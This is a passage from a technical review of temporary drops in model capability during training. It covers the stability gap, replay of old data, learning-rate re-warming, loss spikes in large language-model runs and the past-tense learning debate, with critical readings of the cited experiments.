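| 37% | 0.07 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 2.6 | 35 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 3.2 | 65 |
| 0% | approaches 0.50 | none | never |

With no old data, *y* never moves, *x* goes to 1 and the old loss settles at 0.5. Even a small share of old data eventually brings that loss back to zero. In this example, the amount of replay determines how high the old loss rises and how long the recovery takes.

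The combined training loss would not show this dip. With 37% old data, the combined loss falls from 0.315 at the start to about 0.087 when the loss on the old data peaks.

### The medical-text experiment

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models. They continued training the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical text filtered from a web corpus, and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above its starting level. Its average on common-sense tests also fell and then recovered.

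The medical scores of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 3 trillion tokens, also fell and then rose. This pattern didn't require specialised text. When Guo and colleagues moved a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from its original corpus to another general web corpus, its common-sense scores fell and then rose too.

While the models' medical test scores dropped, their perplexity on encyclopaedia articles about medicine fell steadily. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this fall means the models were getting better at predicting medical text. Guo and colleagues suggest that a medical test requires both medical knowledge and a general ability to follow the task. In their account, the plasticity gradient builds the knowledge from the start, but the stability gradient is at first too weak to protect the general ability.

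They have little direct evidence for this account. Early in training, the proportional change in the weights of the bottom layers was over 1.35 times that in the top layers. They link the top layers to task skills and interpret the small changes there as a sign of a weak stability gradient. But we can't tell from the total change in a weight which data caused it. The main run also had no replay, so any stability gradient had to come from what the medical text had in common with the original data. There was also no control run that continued training on the original data.

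The test scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because the original model scored about chance (between 25% and 26%) on three of the four medical tests in the final comparison. Most of the early fall in the average therefore probably came from the fourth test, PubMedQA, on which the model scored 68.4%.

Guo and colleagues proposed three remedies. They trained for several passes on a 5-billion-token subset instead of once on all 50 billion tokens, chose the highest-quality text for that subset, and kept the proportions of the original pretraining mixture. For the third, they replaced the web-crawl portion (82%) with medical text and left the other sources unchanged.

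| Training of OpenLLaMA-3B | Tokens (billions) | Average medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.2 |
| All the medical text, one pass | 50 | 37.4 |
| The same with 10% replay | 50 | 37.5 |
| Best subset, several passes, 10% replay | 20 | 38.5 |
| Best subset, several passes, original proportions | 20 | 40.7 |

The full recipe gained 4.5 points with 40% of the tokens, and almost half of the gain came from a single test, MedMCQA. Adding 10% replay to the long run barely changed the final medical score. Keeping the original proportions worked better than random replay, perhaps because it preserved small but useful sources such as code and books. However, it also used more old data (18% against 10%).

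With a subset of 1 billion tokens, the early drop was smaller, but the model overfitted and its scores fell in later passes. With 10 billion tokens, the drop returned and the recovery was slower.

The recipe didn't work as well on Llama-3-8B, a stronger model. The training slightly lowered its average medical score, although it improved its medical perplexity. Guo and colleagues suspect that their data didn't match the original mixture, which Meta, the developer, hadn't published.

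The conference version of the paper, *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), reports the drop and recovery across several model sizes and domains. However, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still describes the stability gap as lacking an adequate theoretical explanation.

### Replay and gradual transitions

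Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe ran a closer test of replay in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025). They continued training Llama 2 7B, a model pretrained mostly on English, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. One run used only Basque, and another used Basque with 20% English and the same learning-rate settings.

To measure general ability separately from knowledge of Basque, the researchers wrote a test in which the model must infer a rule from examples. After seeing "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", for instance, it should give the largest number in the next list. The test contains no words, so a model doesn't need to know any particular language to pass it.

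| Llama 2 7B | Rule test (%) | Basque exams (%) | Basque perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Basque training | 44.7 | 27.4 | 23.64 |
| Basque only | 20.1 | 28.9 | 3.58 |
| English throughout | 43.4 | 34.1 | 3.35 |
| English in the first 1,000 steps only | 42.9 | 35.1 | 3.08 |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 42.7 | 34.9 | 2.98 |

Without English in the training data, the score on the rule test fell almost to zero within the first few steps, then climbed slowly to less than half its original level. With English included, the score slipped slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then held steady. Both models became about equally good at predicting Basque text, so perplexity did not reveal the damage. Their accuracy on the Basque exams did diverge, but only around step 3,000, long after the rule-test score had collapsed.

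The run with English in only the first tenth of training is the best evidence for a gradual transition. Removing English at step 1,000 changed the mixture while the learning rate was at its peak, yet the final scores were about as good as with English throughout. This fits the gradient account, because by then the model had partly adapted to Basque and the Basque data no longer produced such large gradients.

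The results were less clear for other languages. Even with 20% English throughout training, the rule-test score fell from 44.7% to 32.6% for Arabic and to 30.8% for Indonesian. Including English made almost no difference to the rule-test score of Llama 3.1 8B, which already handled Basque well. Elhady and colleagues conclude that including English is less necessary when the shift in the data is smaller.

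Two of their supporting results are harder to accept. They report that the weights of the Basque-only model moved further in the first 10 steps than those of the English-Basque model did in the whole run. But the learning rate was warming up over 1,000 steps, so by step 10 it had reached only 1% of its peak.

The weight-averaging result is also puzzling. The published formula keeps 92% of the previous weights and 8% of the updated ones at every step, which makes each update 12.5 times smaller. Yet simply lowering the learning rate tenfold brought the rule-test score to only 29.4% and didn't improve the Basque exam score. The two results conflict unless the method used differed from the published formula.

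*Beyond Static Models* concludes from several studies that replaying old data as 5–15% of the mixture consistently preserves general abilities, but that the best share depends on the model and the task. Abilities that are preserved by the end of training can still dip along the way. Crystal's language scores dipped even with a much larger share of natural language.

### Gaps that replay and similar data do not remove

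The gap can appear even when a network replays all its old data, which suggests that it does not come from having too few old examples. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and, whenever a new task began, continued to train on all the data from every earlier one. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply. On the rotated digits, the average minimum accuracy was 86.7%, compared with a final average of 97.5%.

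This result is consistent with the gradient account, because the slope of the old loss is near zero at the start no matter how many old examples the network trains on. In the two-parameter illustration, the old loss rises even when half the data is old. The result also means that better replay alone can't prevent the gap. Hess and colleagues argue that researchers should also change how the optimiser gets from the old solution to the new one.

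A route that keeps the old loss low often seems to exist. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) reports that, when joint training starts from the old solution, the loss stays low along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. In the illustration, the old loss is likewise zero along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, −1). Gradient flow leaves this line because *y* doesn't move until the old loss has risen.

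Finding such a route during training is harder. Hess and colleagues tried gradient projection. If the combined gradient *g* pointed more than 90 degrees away from the old-data gradient, they removed the conflicting part:

$$\bar g = g - \frac{g^{\top} g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{old}}}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

This simple version had no clear effect on any benchmark. A stricter version, which checks each old task separately, raised the average minimum on the rotated digits from 86.7% to 87.5% under full replay, but lowered the minimum on a harder set of photographs from 22.5% to 2.8%. Later papers, including *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), have had some success with other changes to the update rule.

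The gap can appear even when the kind of data stays the same. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) split image datasets into ten chunks drawn from one distribution and trained on one chunk at a time. They did this on three datasets, each with and without replay. In five of the six cases, accuracy on held-out images dropped suddenly at the start of new chunks. They think noise hid the drops in the sixth.

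They also measured how much chunking lowered accuracy by the end of training. On one image dataset, a network that saw all the data together reached 73.7% accuracy. With ten chunks from the same distribution it reached 63.4%, and with different classes in each chunk it reached 53.0%. About half of the 20.7-point drop therefore came from splitting the data into chunks, and the rest came from giving each chunk different classes.

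Lee and Storkey explain this as a form of overfitting. The network made at least 50 passes over each chunk and learned it almost perfectly. Its loss was then much higher on the next chunk, which caused large updates and forgetting. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so this kind of overfitting should matter less for them. It would matter more in a run that repeated a small dataset many times and then switched to new data.

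Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, continued training networks on data from the same distribution, with access to all the old data, and the stability gap still appeared. A straight, low-loss path to the next solution existed, but the optimiser didn't follow it.

*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) also found that performance can drop on tasks that are still being trained. Its networks learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a cart. They were trained on three tasks in turn, which had identical physics but rotated the measurements of the cart and pole differently. After each switch, the networks continued to practise every earlier task in equal proportion. With all four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly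 or fully.

Pusch and colleagues then tested the networks that lie on the straight lines between the saved checkpoints. For two algorithms, these networks performed about as well on the first task as the checkpoints did, although performance had dipped during training. For the other two, performance also fell along the lines. Even when a good straight path exists, researchers can draw it only after training has reached its end point, so a developer can't use it to decide which way to update the weights at the moment of the switch.

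### Mixing in later data early

Developers can also reduce the effect of a future change in the training data by including some of the later data from the beginning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models in three stages. In their main experiments, they trained 135-million-parameter models first on about 10 billion tokens of general web text, then on a smaller specialised dataset, for example about music, and finally on text about another subject, such as chemistry.

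Some runs included part of the music data in the first stage. The datasets had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so even the largest made up only about 3% of that stage. Right after the music stage, the models with and without early exposure had almost the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less. A score taken just before the training data changes may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the model will retain a skill afterward.

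The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, which might have explained the benefit. Feng and colleagues checked this by fixing the total at one pass over the music data and varying only how much of it came early. Loss on music right after the music stage was lowest when all the music data came in that stage. But after the chemistry stage, it was lower when some of the music data had come earlier, so the larger total did not fully explain the benefit.

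The paper explains the benefit with a simplified two-layer linear network and proves that early exposure changes what this network learns. Some of the network's features serve only the specialised data, while others serve all three datasets but need different values for each. Without early exposure, the network never develops the specialised features, so it adapts by altering the shared ones, and the next stage overwrites those changes. If a specialised feature has strength β and the specialised data makes up a share α of the early mixture, the feature's effective strength is αβ. The network learns the feature only if αβ exceeds a threshold, so a small share is enough when β is large.

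Replay, which meant mixing 1% general text into the specialised stage, also helped the small models retain that stage's material later. In the 1-billion-parameter models, replay helped less with the specialised material but still preserved performance on general text. Early exposure helped at both sizes. The abstract of *Mix Early, Forget Less*, which appears to describe another version of the same study, gives the useful amount of early exposure as a few per cent of the pretraining mixture.

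These results cover only losses that remained at the end of a stage, because Feng and colleagues didn't track dips and recoveries within a stage. Early exposure also doesn't always prevent a dip. Crystal's first phase already contained some code, but its language scores still fell when the share of code rose. The increase may have been too large and sudden for the early exposure to soften its effect.

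### Abrupt effects of the mixing ratio

In the experiments so far, adding more old data reduced forgetting fairly smoothly. But what a model learns from one source can change abruptly with that source's share of the data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many facts from the biographies each model could recall.

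Models with 70 million parameters were each trained for 32 billion tokens, with biographies making up between 10% and 45% of the data. Recall of the biographies was near zero at shares up to 25% and rose steadily above 30%. For 410-million-parameter models trained with a larger set of biographies, recall was near zero up to 30% and reached 80% at a 40% share. Much longer training didn't help below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model with a 20% share still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, though it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

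Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose that one extra unit of capacity would reduce the loss on the biographies by *v* or the loss on web text by *w*. If the biographies make up a share *r* of the data, storing them is worthwhile only when

$$r\,v > (1-r)\,w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \frac{w}{v+w}$$

With the invented values *v* = 4 and *w* = 1, the threshold is 20%. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so *w* is smaller. If *w* falls to 0.5, the threshold drops to about 11%. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls with model size, roughly as a power law. The jump also appeared in the validation loss, so it wasn't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

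The experiment is only indirect evidence about dips, because each point came from a separate run with a fixed mixture. Gu and colleagues didn't cut the biographies' share of the data after a model had learned them. If the capacity argument also holds for knowledge a model already has, cutting a source below its threshold would cause a lasting loss rather than a dip, because training would no longer favor relearning the material. The argument also suggests that two similar changes to the mixture could have very different effects if only one crosses a threshold. Both predictions still need to be tested within a single run.

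A larger model may learn a great deal from a data source that had no effect when developers tested the same share of it on a small model.

### From small models to trillion-token runs

The general pattern has appeared in digit classifiers, pole-balancing networks and language models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it's reasonable to expect it in larger runs. Forgetting tends to be worse when the new data differ more from the old, and including old data in the mixture tends to help the model recover. The contrast between Crystal's and Marin's data changes fits this.

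Part of the gap in image models comes from adding output units for new classes, which most language models don't do. These units usually start with random weights, which cause a very high initial loss. Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, trained an image model on 365 new classes when it was already trained on 1,000. Starting the new units from the average features of their class reduced the gap, as did limiting how much the rest of the network could change. Their combined method needed 16.7 times fewer updates than training on all the data together. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) likewise separates the effect of the output layer from that of the rest of the network.

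A language model's vocabulary normally stays the same when the data mixture changes, so the change adds no untrained outputs that could disrupt the model. The Apertus models that learned to process images and audio are an exception, because they received new kinds of tokens.

Pretraining also differs from these experiments in how completely the model has learned the old data. The gradient account assumes that the network has learned the old data so well that the gradient from those data is almost zero. Image classifiers often come close to this after many passes over a small dataset. A language model in the middle of pretraining is still improving on its current mixture, so the gradient from the old data should counteract a change sooner. The image experiments by Hess and colleagues offer some support for this, because their photograph benchmarks showed no clear gap when they allowed only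 one pass over the new data in each task. But they had also changed the learning rate and batch size, so the number of passes may not be the reason.

The experiments don't help much in predicting how long a dip will last. Hess and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200 to 2,000 steps per task, and the falls and much of the recovery happened within that time. Crystal took about 150,000 steps to regain its HellaSwag score, about 150 times as long as the fall. In the two-parameter illustration, recovery takes about six times as long as the fall. The gradient account does not determine this ratio, which depends on the shape of the loss and on the learning rate.

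Very short losses of skill could also go unnoticed in large runs if they happen between evaluated checkpoints, since the Basque-only model's rule-test score collapsed within a few steps. To find out whether a large model briefly loses skills every time the mixture changes, developers would have to save and test checkpoints at nearly every step just after the change.

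## Learning-rate changes and unstable optimisation

In several of the runs described so far, developers raised the learning rate and changed the data at the same step, so the higher rate may have caused part of any drop. Raising the rate makes a model worse for a while even if the data stay the same.

### How the learning rate affects the loss

Each batch is a small sample of the training data, so its gradient is partly noise. Near a minimum of the loss, this noise keeps pushing the weights away while the true gradient pulls them back. A higher learning rate makes each push larger, so the weights fluctuate at a greater average distance from the minimum.

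A made-up model with a single weight *x* shows the size of the effect. Let the loss be ½*x*² and let the gradient noise ε have a variance of 1. With learning rate η, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(x_t + \varepsilon_t)$$

and after many steps the average loss settles at

$$\frac{\eta}{2(2-\eta)} \approx \frac{\eta}{4}$$

The average loss is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. Raising the rate from 0.01 back to 0.1 therefore increases the loss about tenfold, although the data and the minimum stay the same. The loss completes 90% of this rise in 11 steps. After the rate is cut to 0.01 again, 90% of the recovery takes about 115 steps, because the weights move more slowly at the lower rate. Real optimisers also rescale the gradients, so these numbers don't carry over to language models.

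A cooldown raises a model's score, and re-warming the learning rate removes that gain. Part of the drop after re-warming is therefore a return to the model's level before the cooldown.

### Re-warming on unchanged data

Researchers can find out how much of a drop comes from the learning rate by re-warming a model and continuing to train it on its old data. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) tested re-warming on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They first re-warmed it on SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources, and its held-out loss on the Pile rose. They then re-warmed the original model on 50 billion more tokens of the Pile itself, and the loss rose again.

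Warming up more slowly didn't help. In the SlimPajama runs, Gupta and colleagues used warm-ups of 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the planned tokens, and after 50 billion tokens the losses were almost the same. Starting at the full rate, with no warm-up, only added a brief spike in the first few steps.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in a 405-million-parameter model whose learning rate had fallen to 0.00003 by the end of training on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They raised the rate to its old maximum of 0.0003, or to twice that, and recorded the largest rise in the Pile loss.

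| New peak learning rate | Rise when training on the Pile | Rise when training on SlimPajama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Re-warming on unchanged data produced 29% of the rise at the lower peak learning rate and 44% at the higher one. Changing the data added 0.25 in both cases, so the two effects seem to be additive, though each number comes from a single run. The 0.25 was measured at high learning rates. At a constant rate of 0.00003, the model forgot less of the Pile because each update towards the new data was smaller.

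Ibrahim and colleagues also discarded the optimiser's accumulated state at the start of each phase. This reset could have raised the loss by itself, but it is unlikely to explain the 0.10 rise, because the loss rose in the runs that increased the learning rate but not in the one that kept it constant. In other runs, the loss jumped after a reset at a constant learning rate but recovered immediately.

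A rise of 0.10 is moderate. In the same paper, a 10-billion-parameter model had a Pile loss 0.42 lower than the small model's and a benchmark average 9.5 points higher. Gupta and colleagues measured only perplexity, and Ibrahim and colleagues report benchmark scores only for finished models, so neither experiment shows how many benchmark points a model loses during re-warming.

How much of the loss increase comes from the learning rate also depends on how much the data change. The Pile and SlimPajama overlap heavily. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched the small model to German web text instead of SlimPajama, its loss on the Pile ended 1.39 above its starting value, compared with a rise of at most 0.10 from re-warming alone.

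### Whether the loss recovers

Gupta and colleagues concluded that models don't appear to recover from re-warming on the same data. But their experiment was too short to settle the question, because most of the expected recovery comes when the learning rate falls. The rate was due to reach its minimum after 240 billion tokens, and at 50 billion it was still about 92% of its peak. The published curves from Ibrahim and colleagues stop 100 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token schedule, when the rate was still about 78% of its peak.

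One of their other experiments suggests that the loss does recover. They split SlimPajama into three similar parts of 100 billion tokens each and trained a 405-million-parameter model on the parts in sequence. Some runs re-warmed and decayed the learning rate for every part, and others kept it constant between parts. All the schedules performed about equally well, so repeated re-warming seems to have done little lasting harm when the data distribution stayed the same.

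Gupta and colleagues also found that, during re-warming on the Pile, the model's perplexities on the Pile and SlimPajama rose and fell together in a linear relationship. They suggest that the weights leave a loss minimum and later return towards the same one. The relationship wasn't linear when the model trained on SlimPajama.

Most of the lasting increase in Pile loss seems to come from the change in data. After 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, the small model's Pile loss was 2.44, up from 2.17. With 5% Pile data mixed in (replay) and the same learning-rate schedule, it was 2.23. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay and to 1.79 with it. Re-warming was the same in each pair of runs, so it can't explain the difference.

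### Schedules that avoid re-warming

Ibrahim and colleagues propose "infinite" learning-rate schedules, which resemble warmup-stable-decay, except that the rate first falls from its peak to a moderate value and then stays there across datasets. To release a model, developers apply a final decay. They later resume training from the checkpoint saved before that decay, so they never have to raise the rate again.

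*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared infinite and cosine learning-rate schedules under larger changes of data, using a 570-million-parameter model trained in turn on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, code and German. The model forgot less and scored higher on benchmarks with the infinite schedule than with a cosine schedule that re-warmed for each dataset. This supports the view that re-warming adds to forgetting when the data change.

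The learning-rate schedule can produce an apparent drop in capability. A released model has had its final learning-rate decay, but the next checkpoints in the main run haven't. If developers plot them on one curve, the score falls where training resumes, even though the main run has lost no capability. For a fair comparison, they need to compare the later checkpoints with one from before the decay, at the same learning rate.

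The largest model in *K2-Horizon* ended phase 1 with its learning rate still at its peak, so it had no gain from a cooldown to lose when its data changed. In phase 2, the developers warmed the learning rate up again to the same peak. The training loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. The learning rate had reached only a tenth of its peak by the end of those 100 steps, so most of the jump probably came from text that was harder to predict. The loss was still 0.98 after another 8 trillion tokens.

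Re-warming is a more plausible cause of the 28-point drop on MMLU-Pro in the family's 3.7-billion-parameter model. The K2 Team began mid-training from an average of four late checkpoints, which has much the same effect as a cooldown, and then raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak over 25 billion tokens. But they also changed the data and quadrupled the text length, so we can't tell from the record how much of the drop came from the learning rate.

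### Scores from the middle of a run

A checkpoint from the middle of a run scores lower than a model that finished its learning-rate schedule after the same number of tokens. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured this difference by comparing models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules to checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. For the mathematics tests, they first fine-tuned every model on 100,000 examples, and they counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

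| Tokens (billions) | Schedule | Average of six language tests | MATH, level 1 | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | complete | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | unfinished | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 | complete | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 | unfinished | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The gap on the language tests was only about 0.3 points, which could be chance. On the mathematics tests, the unfinished models were between 2 and 9 points behind. The unfinished models' mathematics scores also fell between 20 and 40 billion tokens, by 2 points on level 1 and 4 on level 2, while the models with complete schedules hardly changed. Someone with only the long run's checkpoints might have concluded that the model was losing mathematical ability. But two checkpoints from one run are too few to rule out noise, and the fine-tuning may have amplified the difference.

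Averaging the weights gives an estimate of the hidden progress without a cooldown, because bounces in different directions partly cancel out. In the one-weight model, the average of four widely spaced checkpoints has a quarter of the usual loss, about the same as cutting the learning rate to a quarter. Marin kept a running average during part of its 8-billion-parameter run:

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.995\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.005\,\theta_t$$

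Here θ is the current weights and the bar marks their average, which mainly reflects the last few hundred steps. On a sample of English web text, the averaged weights had a loss about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the current ones. Bits per byte divides the loss by the length of the text, so it doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. If a token is about 4.5 bytes long, the difference is roughly 0.05 in the units used above.

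The developers were surprised that the gap stayed steady over time. It was 0.017 in the later phase with new data, and it narrowed when they lowered the learning rate. The gap can create a dip only when the learning rate changes, because at a constant rate it understates every checkpoint by the same amount.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't improve every measurement. Early in the same run, Marin's developers doubled the length of the periodic decays from 1,000 steps to 2,000 and kept the data unchanged. The loss fell on most text similar to the training data but rose on several other samples, including posts from Reddit and 4chan. The developers traced the rise to spaces at the end of some test texts. The training texts didn't end with a space, and after a longer decay the model gave those final spaces a lower probability.

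In a side experiment, Marin lowered the learning rate further, from 0.00017 to 0.000017, and the training loss slowly rose. The weights of the output layer were growing out of control. Resetting the optimiser didn't fix this, but a small penalty on large output values did.

### How the schedule affects what a model retains

The learning rate also affects how much of its earlier training data a model retains. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this by running a finished model on its own training batches in their original order. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch from step *t* and $\theta_T$ the final weights, the training re-evaluation curve is

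$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\, \theta_T)$$

The curve has a low point, which marks the data the model retained best, and that point isn't always at the end of training. All the batches come from the same mixture, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them equally well.

Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the old weights slightly at each step before adding the new update. The size of the shrinkage is the learning rate η times a constant λ, the weight decay. The share of update *i* in the final weights is therefore proportional to

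$$c_i = \eta_i\,\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\,\lambda)$$

A high learning rate at step *i* gives that step's data more influence, and high rates at later steps make that influence fade faster. Bergsma and colleagues could predict the shape of the curve from these influence coefficients and an adjustment for how far into training each batch came.

The 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* had a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.06. At those settings, weight decay halves an update's contribution to the weights in about 29,000 steps, or 575 billion tokens. At a tenth of the learning rate, that would take ten times as long. Re-warming therefore makes the influence of old data fade faster, but still much too slowly to cause a sudden drop, since old updates would lose only 0.6% of their contribution over 5 billion tokens. This fading is more relevant to slow declines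 in skills that the new mixture no longer trains.

Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether the re-evaluation curve can guide the placement of data. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mixture that they placed in a different tenth of the run each time. In one schedule, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The models had the lowest loss on code when the code-rich data came before this cut, at the low point of the curve. The training loss dropped quickly after the cut, which makes that look like the best time to add good data, but the updates were then too small for new data to have much effect.

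The same result suggests that changing the mixture late in a cooldown should do less immediate damage to old skills than changing it at the peak learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues tested only finished models, so they didn't measure whether scores dipped during training.

### Loss spikes

Unstable optimisation can lower scores without any planned change in the data or learning rate. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, separates narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and sometimes push benchmark results close to random guessing. When the Ling developers detect a spike, they skip the update and return the data to a later batch. If the spike continues, they lower the learning rate.

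*SPAM* (2025) found that loss spikes usually come with sudden, very large gradients in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so one extreme gradient also distorts later steps. *Spike No More* (2023) traces the large gradients to the design of the network. Spikes are less likely if each layer starts with small weights and adds little to the signal that bypasses it. Models that met these conditions avoided spikes and could train at a higher learning rate.

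The timing of spikes in *K2-Horizon* also suggests that the learning rate matters. In the runs that held the rate at its peak, between 43% and 67% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, not far from an even spread. In the one run with a cosine schedule, 91% did. Most spikes in the earlier *K2-V2*, which also used a cosine schedule, came early too. The K2 Team suspects that the long stretch at the peak rate explains the difference, but the cosine run in *K2-Horizon* also had the smallest model and the shortest training.

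The spikes probably depended on the state of the weights or the optimiser as well as on the data. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. When it restarted from step 196,000 instead, the model passed the same point without spiking. This explanation assumes that the batches were the same each time.

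Another spike in that run lasted long enough to look like a dip. The loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and was still elevated 433 steps (about 14.5 billion tokens) later, when the team abandoned that branch and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In phase 1, 69% of the spikes happened on branches that the team later discarded. Benchmark curves for the final run omit those branches, so they understate how often a model's abilities collapse during training.

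### Spikes in three large runs

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had frequent loss spikes. The developers limited the size of gradients and updates and skipped suspicious steps, which made the spikes milder but didn't stop them. After a spike around step 80,000, the loss didn't return to its previous level. Marin's account of the repair describes the remaining rise as tiny in absolute terms, but the developers took it as a warning. Rebuilding the optimiser's state and switching to another optimiser helped only briefly.

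QK-Norm, the normalisation step that finally stopped the spikes, rescales the query and key vectors that each attention layer compares, so that their size can't grow without limit. The loss rose at first because the existing attention layers had learned to work without QK-Norm. It recovered after about 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's account of the repair, or 10 billion according to the retrospective.

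The recovery may look faster than it was, because a low learning rate reduces the loss by itself. The developers also re-warmed the learning rate over 1,000 steps, or about 34 billion tokens, and the loss caught up while the rate was still at most a third of its peak. The loss overshot, which the developers attribute to the warm-up, but then settled slightly below its old level, so the repair did no lasting harm.

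A spike can also affect one kind of data more than others. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports several spikes that mainly affected code early in the training of MAI-Base-1, a model with about a trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens. The model's sparse layers contain 512 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. During these spikes, the router sent a disproportionate number of tokens to a few experts. The loss recovered quickly each time without intervention.

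Microsoft AI reports this only as a correlation. The code may have overloaded the experts, or an unstable router may have hurt code most. In either case, a coding benchmark could fall while others held steady, and developers might wrongly blame the data mixture. Microsoft AI gives the training loss across these spikes but no benchmark scores.

The spikes in K2 Diamond are better suited to studying the effect on abilities. LLM360 (2024), the project behind the model, describes two. The first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The second began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about eight. Each checkpoint covers roughly 4 billion tokens, so the spikes lasted about 130 billion and 30 billion tokens, far longer than most.

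LLM360 released and evaluated the checkpoints from both spikes, and paired each with a normal checkpoint from the same point in training. For the first spike, the normal run restarted from checkpoint 160, just before the spike began. If the restart kept the same data and learning rate, the score difference within each pair measures only the damage from the spike.

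## Dips that occur while the data mixture stays fixed

A benchmark score can fall and recover even when developers keep the data mixture fixed. If a model learns a rough pattern before it learns the exceptions, its answers can get worse until it learns them. Researchers argued as early as the 1980s about such dips in small networks that learned the English past tense.

### The past-tense debate

Many young children say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" for a while and later return to "went". In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland imitated this sequence with a network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense (*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*). They trained it on 10 common verbs, eight of them irregular, for 10 passes. They then added 410 verbs at once, most of them regular, and trained on the full set for another 190 passes.

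Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 passes the network favoured forms such as "gived" over "gave", and then it slowly returned to favouring the correct forms. Performance on the regular verbs did not dip.

Two years later, Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, objected that the change in the training data had caused the drop. The new verbs raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80% just as performance began to fall. They argued that the network could have produced almost any curve if the data had been changed in other ways. They also found in records of children's speech that regular verbs made up close to half of the children's verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their training schedule exaggerated how abrupt the change was, but they thought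 the schedule was a fair approximation because children's vocabularies grow rapidly.

The 1986 dip followed a change of data mixture, much as Crystal's did. The network had seen each irregular verb only 10 times before the change. Pinker and Prince wondered whether, with 190 passes before the change, it would have learned those verbs well enough to avoid the errors entirely, and the same question applies to Crystal.

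Later experiments removed the abrupt change. Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (1991), describes work with Virginia Marchman in which a network learned the same 500 invented verbs from start to finish. In many of the simulations, the network still applied the regular pattern to irregular verbs for a time and later corrected itself. It also began making errors on some verbs that should have stayed unchanged in the past tense, like "hit", after it had already learned them correctly. Plunkett attributes the errors to the network using one set of weights for every type of verb, so that adjusting the weights to the most common pattern temporarily worsens performance on the others.

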